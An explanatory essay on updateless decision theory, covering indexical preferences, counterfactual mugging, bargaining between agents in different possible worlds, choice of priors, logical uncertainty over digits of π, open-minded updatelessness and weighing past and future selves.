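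Greaves partly answers Price's doubt by pointing out that even in a single world, someone could rank whole gambles however she liked without contradicting herself. The axioms of decision theory exclude many of these rankings, and people accept the axioms because they find them intuitive and like the advice that follows. Greaves thinks the axioms are just as reasonable for branching. But they appeal to people in the ordinary case partly because only one outcome will happen, so Price's doubt still has force. Dai's theory allows the parent's preference, because the utility of a list of histories need not be a sum of values for the individual worlds. However, an agent with such utilities may have no single number for how much it cares about each world.

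Evidence raises another problem for this view, because people use probability both to decide how to act if quantum mechanics is true and to explain why their observations support the theory. After ten measurements with equal amplitudes, every sequence of results occurs in some branch, including ten "ups", which has a weight of 1/1,024. Greaves recognises that the Everettian must explain why frequencies close to the Born rule confirm quantum mechanics when all the other frequencies occur as well. She thinks caring by branch weight is enough, given a plausible but not self-evident account of confirmation. A physicist in the branch with ten "ups" would still have good grounds to doubt a correct theory, and the fact that her earlier self cared little about her does not explain why physicists in other branches should trust their results.

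## What changes when an agent is placed in another world

Placing an agent in another world could mean moving it there, imagining that it had existed there from the start, or correcting its mistake about where it already is. These changes affect its preferences differently, and moving the agent does not involve the measure of possible worlds.

If a ship takes an agent from Earth to Mars, the agent changes planets but stays in the same possible world, because Earth, Mars and the voyage belong to one history with one measure. The move gives the agent no reason to reweight any possible world, though it may change what the agent works for. If its goal is that "the planet I am on" should flourish, it switches from helping Earth to helping Mars, but if its goal is that "the planet I was built on" should flourish, it keeps helping Earth.

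In the discussion of Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, a reader compares a goal about oneself to a number stored in a computer that gives the location of some data in its files. The number still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but it leads to something else if someone copies it to a computer with different files. An agent that cares about "me" likewise cares about the same individual after a voyage, because the goal and the individual travel together.

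Suppose that one program runs in two possible worlds, A and B. Nothing travels between them, and neither instance was ever in the other's world. If the program's goal is that "the world I am in" should go well, the instance in A wants A to go well and the instance in B wants B to go well, even though their goals are worded identically.

An agent in B that believes it is in A is wrong about what its own goal requires, because "the world I am in" has meant B all along. When it learns the truth, it has reason to regret some of its acts as mistakes, although an instance in A that did the same things for the same reasons made no mistake.

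### A button that helps one world and harms another

A constructed example shows how these goals come apart. World A contains a button, and if the program presses it, A's people gain 3 units of welfare. In world B, a predictor works out whether the program would press the button in A. If it would, the predictor takes 8 units from B's people. Let m be A's share of the total measure, so that B's share is 1 − m. Pressing is then worth

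3m − 8(1 − m) = 11m − 8

which is positive only if m is greater than 8/11, or about 0.73.

An updateless agent that cares about both worlds in proportion to their measure follows this rule whichever world it is in. At equal measure, pressing is worth −2.5, so the agent in A refrains and the people around it go without the 3 units. If m is 0.9, pressing is worth 1.9, and the agent in B approves of the policy even though the people around it lose 8 units.

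An agent that cares about "the world I am in" presses in A whatever the value of m. In B, it wishes its counterpart in A would not press. An agent that cares only about B refuses to press even when it is in A. In the table, an agent that does not yet know which world it is in treats m as its chance of being in A.

| What the agent cares about | Before it knows its world | In A | In B | Same verdict throughout? |
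|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world it is in | Press if m > 8/11 | Press | Don't press | No |
| Whichever world is actual, after updating | Press if m > 8/11 | Press | Don't press | No |
| Both worlds by measure, without updating | Press if m > 8/11 | Press if m > 8/11 | Press if m > 8/11 | Yes |
| Only A | Press | Press | Press | Yes |
| Only B | Don't press | Don't press | Don't press | Yes |

The agent in the second row wants to help anyone who exists, and its goal contains no "I". But once it learns that it is in A, it concludes that B's people don't exist and that pressing harms nobody. Its verdicts shift for the same reason that an updating agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Removing indexical preferences therefore doesn't make verdicts stable if the agent still updates.

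An agent already placed in A that cares about its own world can consider every fact about B, including the loss of 8, and still approve of pressing. But if A and B have equal measure, the same agent, reflecting before placement, would have wanted a rule against pressing.

The verdicts in the last three rows stay the same from every standpoint, but this is weak evidence for them. Caring only about B passes this test just as caring about both worlds does, even though it leads an agent surrounded by A's people to ignore them completely.

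An agent can also be wrong about which world it is in. Suppose B contains a dummy button, and the predictor there works out what the program would do on seeing either kind of button. The agent cares about the world it is in, assigns probability q to being in A, and treats its choice as determining what the predictor concludes. Pressing is then worth 3q − 8(1 − q), so the threshold for pressing is again 8/11. While the agent is unsure where it is, it behaves like the updateless agent with m equal to q. If a misleading sign in B convinces it that it is in A, it presses and B's people lose 8. It will regret this because it cared all along about the world it was in, which was B.

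### Whether indexical preferences can be stable

Dai asked how an agent could come to care more about itself than about others, and whether it would want to stay that way. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three possible designs:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as it does for AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
- The agent has a fixed utility function over whole worlds, and this function contains a detailed description of the agent.
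- The agent begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

According to Dai, only the fixed design is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with it would not want to change how it chooses. Agents with the other two designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, though before the coin toss they would have wanted to be agents who pay. But people can't have started with the fixed design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

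Some readers answered that a person needs only a way of pointing to herself, not a description. This may explain how people come to favour themselves, but it doesn't make the preference stable. If someone copies her, each copy will use the same pointer to refer to a different person.

One reader doubted that refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging was a fault, so Dai offered a case that involves only the actual world. An egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist expects to be either copy with equal probability, the generous choice is worth ½ · 2 = 1 to him and the selfish choice is worth ½ · 1 = ½, so he wants the chooser to be generous. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will take the 1 unit for itself, so the egoist has a reason to turn himself into another kind of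 agent before the copying.

Dai sees more than one way to repair an agent whose values change with its observations. The agent could freeze its present values, which is what it would choose if it judged by those values. A person might instead regard the changes as mistakes and restore her earlier values. If she restores the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish.

In the button example, these repairs lead to opposite choices. If the two worlds have equal measure, an agent in A that freezes its values still cares only about A and presses the button, while one that rewinds its values cares about both worlds again and doesn't press it. Dai did not choose between the repairs, but allowed that people might keep an "irrational" decision theory because they value having one that isn't too alien.

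More than a decade later, his *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) still listed the problem among several unsolved ones, since humans seem to have indexical values and updateless decision theory can't use them without modification. The theory does allow an agent to value one copy of itself more than another, provided it keeps the same preference after finding out which copy it is.

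A researcher who replied to that post regards the instability as an ordinary failure of rationality, since it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. The researcher compares the problem to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers £50 today to £60 tomorrow but also prefers £60 in 31 days to £50 in 30. Such a person disagrees with her later self, and the researcher thinks rational agents should be able to settle these disagreements by internal negotiation. The comparison is limited because a discounter cares to some extent about tomorrow, which gives her something to negotiate with, while a purely selfish copy that already has the choice in front of it gains nothing by being generous.

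Such a copy can also point out that it never made the commitment. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni supports this kind of answer with Hedden's view of a person's earlier and later selves. The view applies at least as well to instances in different possible worlds, since they never had a moment together when they could have agreed on anything. Someone who holds this view can accept every entry in the table and still deny that the changing verdicts are a defect.

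*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their characteristics over time, and studies several versions of updateless decision theory. Results like these can show that an agent will keep a goal, but not whether the goal is good.

### Earth and Htrae

In an online exchange about updateless decision theory, one participant described a case where a stable goal about "my world" has terrible results. Artificial agents on Earth and on an alien planet all run the same updateless program and aim to maximise the welfare of creatures in "the world I'm from". If the agents adopt a policy S, the aliens create a utopia worth 1 to the agents on the alien planet, and those on Earth get nothing. If they reject S, the agents on Earth can build a utopia worth 10, and those on the alien planet get nothing.

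There are a million times as many of these agents on Htrae as on Earth, so the program gives itself a prior probability of roughly 999,999 in a million of being there. Following S is worth about

0.999999 · 1 + 0.000001 · 0 ≈ 1

and rejecting it is worth

0.999999 · 0 + 0.000001 · 10 = 0.00001

The agents on Earth therefore follow S. They give up the better utopia, and the participant who proposed the case thought this could also kill everyone on Earth.

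The other participant first replied that this might be a good trade. Changing an agent's probabilities can affect its choices in the same way as changing its utilities, so he saw the prior as part of what the agents value. On that reading, the agents are acting correctly on their values, but the designers gave them the wrong values.

The million-to-one ratio, however, comes from the number of artificial agents, not the number of creatures whose welfare is at stake. As with selfish preferences, someone has to decide how to convert "the world I'm from" into a utility for whole outcomes. Htrae's utopia counts a million times if every agent's result counts separately, but if each planet counts once, S is worth 1 and rejecting it is worth 10. The agents' choice of S therefore depends on a way of counting that their designers could have rejected. Earth and Htrae may also be two planets in a single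 history, in which case no measure over possible worlds gives either more weight.

The second participant proposed that the agents update only on information about what their goal refers to. An agent that wakes on Earth would learn that "the planet I'm on" means Earth and would stop working for Htrae. It would remain updateless about everything else. This prevents the disaster, and the agent on Earth builds the utopia worth 10.

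The arrangement's proposer recognised that it can also lose gains from trade. Suppose an agent is equally likely to wake on either planet. One policy makes Earth 1 unit worse off and Htrae 10 units better off, and another does the reverse. If the agent adopts both before waking, each planet ends up 9 units better off. If it waits until it knows it is on Earth, it no longer has a reason of its own to make Earth worse off for Htrae's sake. But S offers no such trade, because nothing on Htrae makes up for what Earth loses.

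The two instances might still bargain after waking, if each can tell how its decisions are connected to the other's. Before waking, a single program decides for both of its possible futures, so it can settle the terms without losing anything. The proposer concluded that how updateless an agent should be depends partly on how much bargaining to build in and how much to leave until later.

The first participant objects to the proposal with an example. A predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and $10 in an opaque one if it expects the agent to take only one box, and otherwise leaves both empty. The agent sees the $1,000. An agent that updates on what "Earth" means could infer that Earth is a place where both boxes hold money. Since it cares only about Earth, it takes both, expecting $1,010. But the predictor would have foreseen this, so agents that reason this way find the boxes empty.

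The agent plausibly learns nothing from the contents of the boxes about which planet its goal refers to, but the proposal needs a general rule for separating facts about the goal from other facts about the world. We cannot derive that rule from the agent's choices if the same choices fit many combinations of probability and utility. The proposer suggested letting the agent rely on human intuitions about who counts as "the same as" the people on Earth, so that it would also act for people in a simulation the predictor runs. He admitted that this might be vacuous, because it leaves the hard part of the problem to the humans.

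### Whether "what happens to me" has a value of its own

The verdicts in the button example depend on the assumption that an outcome for "my world" can be scored separately from what happens elsewhere. Dai questioned a similar assumption in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Under the axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Dai thinks this makes sense when p is the probability that a possible world is actual, because only one of the outcomes will occur. If p is instead the probability of being in a certain place, both outcomes occur, and they may affect each other's value.

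In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button gives you a red vaccine, and the second gives you a blue one. The third gives the red vaccine to the original and the blue one to the copy. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine. If exactly one vaccine works and you have no idea which, pressing the first button in both rooms succeeds half the time, while pressing the third in both always succeeds.

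"I get the red vaccine" has no value of its own here, because red is better for you if your counterpart gets blue and worse if your counterpart gets red. You can instead value what happens in both rooms together. But then pressing a given button has the same consequences whichever room you are in, so the probability that you are the original doesn't affect the calculation.

A reader gave a version with money. You enter a room twice, with your memory erased in between, and press one of two buttons each time. The first pays $100 with probability p at every press. The second pays $150 with probability p, but only once. Since you can't tell the visits apart, you press the same button on both. The first button is worth 200p and the second is worth

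150(1 − (1 − p)²) = 300p − 150p²

so the second is better only if p is below 2/3, even though $150 is always better than $100. The reader explained this without giving up the axiom. Across the two visits, the second button does not really offer a probability p of $150 per press, because an earlier win may already have emptied it.

Both examples concern places within one possible world, and in both the agent's goal covers everyone involved. An agent with such a goal doesn't need a probability of being in one place or the other. But the examples don't show that a purely selfish agent is confused, since it can value "I get the vaccine" whatever its copy receives. In the discussion, however, Nesov claimed that Dai's point also applies to ordinary uncertainty, because different possible worlds can trade with each other.

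### Bargaining between versions in different worlds

Suppose a history splits into two possible worlds with equal probability, and a different agent develops in each. Each agent can produce either 3 units of what it values or 8 units of what the other values. Each goal receives an expected ½ · 3 = 1.5 units if the agents serve their own goals, and ½ · 8 = 4 units if they serve each other's. In the discussion, Nesov used this structure, without these numbers, to argue that worlds can trade even though nothing passes between them.

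One objector replied that whatever the second agent produces is useless to the first, who isn't there to enjoy it. Nesov answered that people do care about places where they are absent. Few would accept eternal torture for everyone after their own death in return for a penny a day while they lived. This is a good answer for goals about things that can exist in either world, such as suffering. It doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about "the world I am in", because that agent places no value on anything the other one makes.

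Such agents can still bargain if their choices have effects in each other's worlds. In the button example, world B could have its own button, which gives B's people 3 and costs A's people 8 through a second predictor. Each world then loses 5 if both instances press and nothing if both refrain. An agent in A that cares only about A now has a reason to refrain, provided its counterpart will choose as it does. With a single button it had no such reason, because its counterpart had nothing to offer in return.

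Another objector thought the deal was just a prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in separate possible worlds, and that Nesov had not given rational agents a reason to cooperate. Nesov accepted that each agent must be able to tell whether the other would keep to the deal. In counterfactual mugging the predictor provides this knowledge, but most agents lack such definite knowledge of their counterparts in other worlds.

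Agents with the same utility function have nothing to bargain over. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that if all the players in a game share a utility function, then "everyone using updateless decision theory" is an equilibrium, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium also gives every player the highest possible expected utility. The result covers an updateless agent that weighs A and B by measure, since its instances rank outcomes identically. It doesn't cover cases where the players value the same outcome differently, such as the prisoner's dilemma or instances that each care about their own world.

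Dai inferred from Nesov's idea that probability would affect an agent's bargaining power. In the trade above, suppose that the first world has a measure of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Without a trade, the first agent's goal receives 0.9 · 3 = 2.7. If both agents worked entirely for each other, it would receive only 0.1 · 8 = 0.8, so the first agent would refuse. But it might devote a fraction f of its effort to the second agent's goal in return for all of the second agent's effort. The two goals would then receive

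2.7(1 − f) + 0.8 and 7.2f

Without a trade, the second agent's goal receives 0.1 · 3 = 0.3. Both agents gain from a trade if f is between about 4 and 30 percent. They have to settle on one number in that range without communicating, and each prefers a different end.

Dai asked what rule would select the compromise, and whether it would have to be so obviously fair that everyone could adopt it without discussion. The exchange produced no definite rule. Five years later, Fallenstein wrote in *SUDT* that the only games anyone had any idea how to solve with updateless decision theory were very symmetric ones.

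Dai also wondered whether such trade would lead all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds to adopt one set of compromise preferences. Nesov saw hope for humanity in this, because an artificial intelligence that wanted only paperclips might wipe us out and later restore us, as its side of a bargain with a friendly artificial intelligence that people could have built instead. A critic replied that there are so many possible preferences that ours would receive almost no weight. Nesov thought our weight would depend on how likely people had been to succeed, and that the artificial intelligence would count only agents able to give it something in return. This leaves fewer preferences to weigh against ours, but nobody can list those agents or their probabilities, so we still can't estimate our weight.

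### Influence in larger worlds

Possible worlds may also differ enormously in how much they can contain. Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) considers a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, in a universe that turns out to be small. Before learning its size, she should have agreed to trade influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. Dai suggests that she might therefore act as if she had made that trade. He adds that the total utilitarian could be one part of a person who is unsure which moral theory is right.

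Suppose a person holds two moral views, and each controls half the resources in a small universe that can support 1 unit of welfare and in a large one that can support 1,000. The universes have equal measure. The total utilitarian view expects ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 500 = 250.25 units from its share. The other view cares only about the fraction of each universe that it controls, which averages 50 percent. If the utilitarian view trades its half of the small universe for one more percentage point of the large one, it expects ½ · 510 = 255 units, and the other view controls an average of 74.5 percent. Both views prefer this trade, but if the person learns that she lives in the small universe, her utilitarian side must honour the deal and control nothing there. An updating total utilitarian has the same reason to refuse as an updating agent asked for $100.

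Dai recognises that a total utilitarian may reject this argument, and looks for influence that does not depend on an imaginary deal. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposes, many universes much richer than ours may contain simulations of ours. Our descendants might escape such a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also release them out of altruism or a wish for company.

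Agents who escaped a simulation into the richer universe outside it would still be in the same possible world, because that universe contains the computer that runs the simulation. Their escape would not increase the measure of any possible world, but they could affect far more of the one they were in. If they cared about "the universe I am in", they would have to decide whether that still meant the simulation they had left.

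An agent may not need to be placed in another world to influence it. Beings in a larger universe might reason about our decisions and act on their conclusions without running a simulation. Our choices would then matter there the way the program's choice in A matters in B.

Dai thinks attempts to use this influence could easily go wrong, because each step depends on philosophical questions that experiments seem unable to answer. People might overlook a way of affecting larger universes, miscalculate its value, or fail to work out how to value the strange things they find there. He is also unsure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a vast promised reward outweighs its tiny probability. He therefore recommends that people get better at philosophy, with help from artificial intelligence that is good at it, until they can work out what they should do.

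## Which prior an agent should go back to when it reflects

An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging because its prior measure gives enough weight to the world with the reward. But no actual agent chose its prior before it had learned anything. People get their starting assumptions from evolution, upbringing and schooling, all of which happened in this world. An agent that wants to reflect as if it had not yet observed anything has to decide how many of those influences to undo.

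### Where priors come from

An agent can't undo all of its updates and still have a measure, because any measure contains some information, as Dai points out in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. Someone who knows nothing about dragons might give equal weight to their existing and not existing, which makes the chance of dragons 1/2. With as much reason, she might give equal weight to red dragons, green dragons and no dragons, which makes it 2/3.

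A preference for simple worlds isn't neutral either, because it already reflects the success of physics. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that this world is the most just of all worlds and full of miracles. Someone who had resolved to care only about mathematically simple worlds would have to walk away from it.

Putting such evidence into the prior changes which prior the agent goes back to. Suppose a person's original prior gave simple worlds 1 percent, and the success of physics is 99 times as likely in those worlds as in the rest. Updating raises their share to 50 percent. If she then reflects from that 50 percent, she has cut the weight of the other worlds from 99 percent to 50, although an updateless agent is supposed to keep their original weight. Matolcsi's own distributions give simplicity little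 weight, but this world is also where he learned to value drama and beauty.

In the discussion of Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts that priors are subjective. Agents with a given prior are likely to do well in the worlds it favours, so no prior is best everywhere. Dai had said he would find a subjective or arbitrary answer pretty unsatisfying. Kosoy expects reasonable priors to differ only by a constant factor, but such a factor can still reverse a single decision, as it can when it comes from the choice of universal machine.

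### A mugging over a digit of π

An agent may also have to set aside the results of its own reasoning. Suppose counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each parity a weight of 1/2, so paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Once the agent calculates that the digit is even, it gives odd a weight of 0, and paying is worth −$100.

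Unlike the coin's result, the trillionth digit of π is the same in every possible world, so an agent that pays must keep giving weight to something it has proved impossible. The predictor might also have calculated the digit before making the offer. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, rules this out by having the predictor ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then use that number to choose which digit of π to use.

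Whether the agent should pay depends on how much of its reasoning counts as part of the prior. Suppose each calculation below indicates "even".

| Reasoning about the digit included in the prior | Weight of odd | Prior value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| A rough calculation, right 95 percent of the time | 1/20 | $405 |
| A careful calculation, right 99.9 percent of the time | 1/1000 | −$89.90 |
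| A proof | 0 | −$100 |

An agent can't go back to before all reasoning, because if it knew no arithmetic it couldn't work out what its policies were worth. Paying also looks less reasonable the closer the digit is to the start of π, where most people know the digits by heart.

The researcher Richard Ngo compares a remote digit with the fact that there are infinitely many primes. An agent can set aside its knowledge of the digit and keep the rest of its mathematics, but the fact about primes is hard to set aside while still doing mathematics at all. It's also unclear what would have happened if the number of primes were finite. Before paying, the agent would want to know how the predictor decides this and whether it does so fairly.

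Dai's 2023 post lists this among the reasons decision theory has become more puzzling. Updateless decision theory once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but Dai doesn't see how to make the most obvious extension of it to logical facts work.

### Using information selectively

Soto sees the digit as an example of a general trade-off. Letting an act depend on information helps the agent in some situations and makes it lose the benefits of a policy in others. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees. An agent that expects a quiz-show host to ask for the digit can plan to calculate it, answer, and then forget it, and still pay in a mugging.

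The difficulty is that the agent has to make this plan before it knows which situations it will face. If it learns everything first and then decides which of that information to use, that decision already depends on everything it has learned.

One reader proposed updating on calculations but never on observations. The agent then pays in a mugging decided by a coin and refuses in one decided by a digit. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the reader accepted whatever it would lose in muggings over digits. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. The reader thought the line was clear for any agent with a defined channel for observations, because everything the agent works out internally counts as calculation. But on that definition the agent refuses if it calculated the digit itself and pays if it read the digit off a calculator's screen,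 and it is hard to see why this should make a difference.

### Going back as far as possible

Every fact the agent keeps rules out some possibilities, and with them some bargains that would have looked good before it learned that fact. This is a reason to go back to the earliest prior it can. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* tests that idea with a predictor who returns a week after the first mugging and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives each result a chance of one half, so the agent makes the same calculation and pays again. If the predictor came back every week for a year, the agent would lose $5,200 in the actual world, even though each payment would have an expected value of $4,950 under its prior.

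A very early prior is also a poor guide to what other agents will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. A driver who waits will have to swerve if the other has already committed to going straight, so each has a reason to commit first. Even thinking about the other driver may reveal that she is stubborn, so each has a reason to commit before thinking. If both commit on a guess that the other will give way, they crash.

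Each driver may have followed the best policy under her own prior. Soto doubts that greater intelligence would remove the problem, because a cleverer agent may face cleverer opponents. He compares the situation to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves.

### Binding oneself only from now on

An agent could instead keep everything it has learned so far and commit only for the future, as DiGiovanni thinks it should if it can. It then wouldn't have to reconstruct a point of view it may never have had. It would pay in cases that depend on digits it hadn't yet calculated when it made the commitment, and refuse in cases that depend on digits it already knew.

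However, the outcome depends heavily on when an agent commits. Suppose twins both calculate the digit on Wednesday and meet the predictor on Thursday. One committed on Tuesday and pays. The other first thought of committing on Wednesday evening and refuses, although she has the same values and information. DiGiovanni can accept this, because only one of them committed. Someone who hoped that reflection would show which policy was right will find it less satisfactory. Soto adds that if people fixed their priors today, they wouldn't know what they were missing.

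Some agents have no reason to bind themselves. In a case from Dai's 2023 post, two updateless agents and one causal agent play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and nobody knows who the causal agent is. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each updateless agent expects ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects and gets 5, but would get only 3 if it became updateless. Dai thinks such cases remove a major argument for updateless decision theory, that other agents would want to adopt it.

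### Letting a slower part of the agent set policy

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski divides an agent's reasoning between a short computation and a long one. Both use a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The short computation selects a policy for using the results of the long one.

The part that sets policy can also keep learning, but more slowly. Suppose the fast part of an agent computes the trillionth digit of π after one day, and the slow part, with a thousandth of the computing time, computes it after a thousand days. For almost three years, the agent knows that the digit is even but still pays, because the slow part gives odd a weight of 1/2. The agent refuses to pay once the slow part has also computed the digit.

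Ngo similarly describes a commitment as a part of the mind that still influences decisions but has stopped learning. He finds something like this in people who become very angry whenever someone mistreats them in a certain way. The anger may harm them on a particular occasion, but it makes them harder to mistreat.

The method doesn't specify how long the short run should be. A run that is too short gives chaotic probabilities, while a longer one may include knowledge the agent needed to ignore. Ngo asked why one couldn't start from an even earlier state of the inductor, but the probabilities in that state would be more chaotic. Demski himself doesn't expect the method to give the kind of insight that a real solution would.

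### When a new hypothesis comes to mind

An earlier prior may leave out a possibility. Someone might discover halfway through a board game that it has a rule she had never thought of. Ordinary updating can't help her, because it only redistributes weight among possibilities she has already considered.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call an updateless agent closed-minded if it ignores such discoveries and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given all the hypotheses it can now think of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

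Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in its own interest. If she would keep going whatever it did, it swerves and she scores 0. If she would give way, it keeps going and she scores −1. If they crash, she scores −10. Alice plans to keep going, but the predictor keeps going too. She then considers for the first time that the predictor might be crazy and would keep going whatever her policy was.

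If the prior should have given the crazy type a weight of p, continuing is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve when p is above 1/10. The table sets p at 1/2.

| Alice's policy | Score against a normal predictor | Score against a crazy predictor | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going regardless (closed-minded) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors (open-minded) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

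The predictor's move only brings to Alice's attention the possibility that the predictor is crazy. Unlike an updating agent, she doesn't treat the move as evidence for that possibility.

A normal predictor can exploit this. It knows that if it keeps going, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so she scores −1 when she could have had 0. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit it like this. Such an agent never swerves for a normal predictor, but it crashes into a crazy one. They prefer the exploitable agent because it does better under the prior that Alice now thinks she should have had.

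According to a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, an agent making a commitment recognises the limits of its awareness and defers to its better-informed later self. This is a considerable concession, because updateless decision theory normally gives the earlier self authority over the later one. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent may also revise its prior through philosophical reflection on how to set priors. These revisions need a limit. If the agent in counterfactual mugging could revise its prior to match everything it now knows, it would give the reward world no weight and refuse to pay, like any updating agent.

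It is also unclear how to weight a new hypothesis. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' weights. If A had twice the weight of B and a new hypothesis C gets 40 percent, A falls to 40 percent and B to 20. Critics reply that thinking of C may be relevant to the comparison between A and B. The rule also doesn't determine C's weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, applies the standard arguments about responding to evidence to this kind of change and finds that they constrain it much less than they constrain responses to evidence. Two open-minded agents could therefore give crazy predictors weights of 5 and 20 percent, and only the second would swerve.

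Open-mindedness doesn't help with the digit of π, since the agent knew all along that the digit might be even.

### Earlier beliefs and present values

Updateless decision theory usually combines an earlier state of belief with the agent's present utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious. The earlier self has less information and has had less time to think. If the agent goes back so far that this self doesn't know who or where it is, it's unclear how it could know what it cares about.

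Perhaps the earlier self should choose both the agent's policy and how the agent acquires values. But if it measures success by whatever values the agent ends up with, it will choose values that are easy to satisfy. In a world where a day's work produces ten lollipops or one paperclip, it would have the agent learn to love lollipops. Ngo suggests going back to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how one's values should develop, and using those to judge both the policy and the way of acquiring values. This brings updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory, and the agent has to decide which earlier values to go back to as well as which beliefs. Ngo came to doubt the whole idea of going back to a less informed self and letting it make commitments.

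Nesov has questioned whether an updateless agent has any reason to maximise expected utility. The usual reason is that an agent's separate choices should be coherent, but an updateless agent makes only one choice, of a policy, so there is no other choice for it to be coherent with. A defender could reply that the axioms of expected utility also apply to preferences among the policies the agent rejects. But an agent that chooses only once can't trade its way to a loss through a series of inconsistent choices, so it needs some other reason to accept those axioms. Nesov still finds coherence between acts a natural principle, and treats that as a reason to question updatelessness.

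### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers how to make decisions when one's values change over a lifetime. One of his examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but now cares only about physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. If she went back to her earlier values, she would choose the band, but it is hard to see why values she has abandoned should decide the matter.

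Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. In another of his examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 percent of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but expects that once he retires, he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose the charity is worth 10 to him now and 2 later, and the children's inheritance is worth 4 now and 9 later. If his present self has weight w and his later self 1 − w, signing is worth 2 + 8w and not signing is worth 9 − 5w. He should sign if w is greater than 7/13, or about 0.54.

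This method extends to counterfactual mugging if measure stands for how much an agent cares about each world. Before the toss, the agent gives A and B half its care each. After updating on being in A, it gives all of it to A. If the earlier self has weight v and the later self 1 − v, the average gives B a weight of v/2. Paying is better when v/2 exceeds 1/101, so v only has to exceed about 2 percent. With a reward of $150 instead of $10,000, v would have to exceed 80 percent.

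If measure stands for belief, the agent has no good reason to take this average. It knows which world it is in, and mixing in its earlier credences would only discard evidence. Even if measure stands for care, someone has to set the weights, and Pettigrew also asks whether the utilities of different selves can be compared at all. The agent can't settle v by asking its selves, because the one before the toss would set v to one and the one after would set it to zero.
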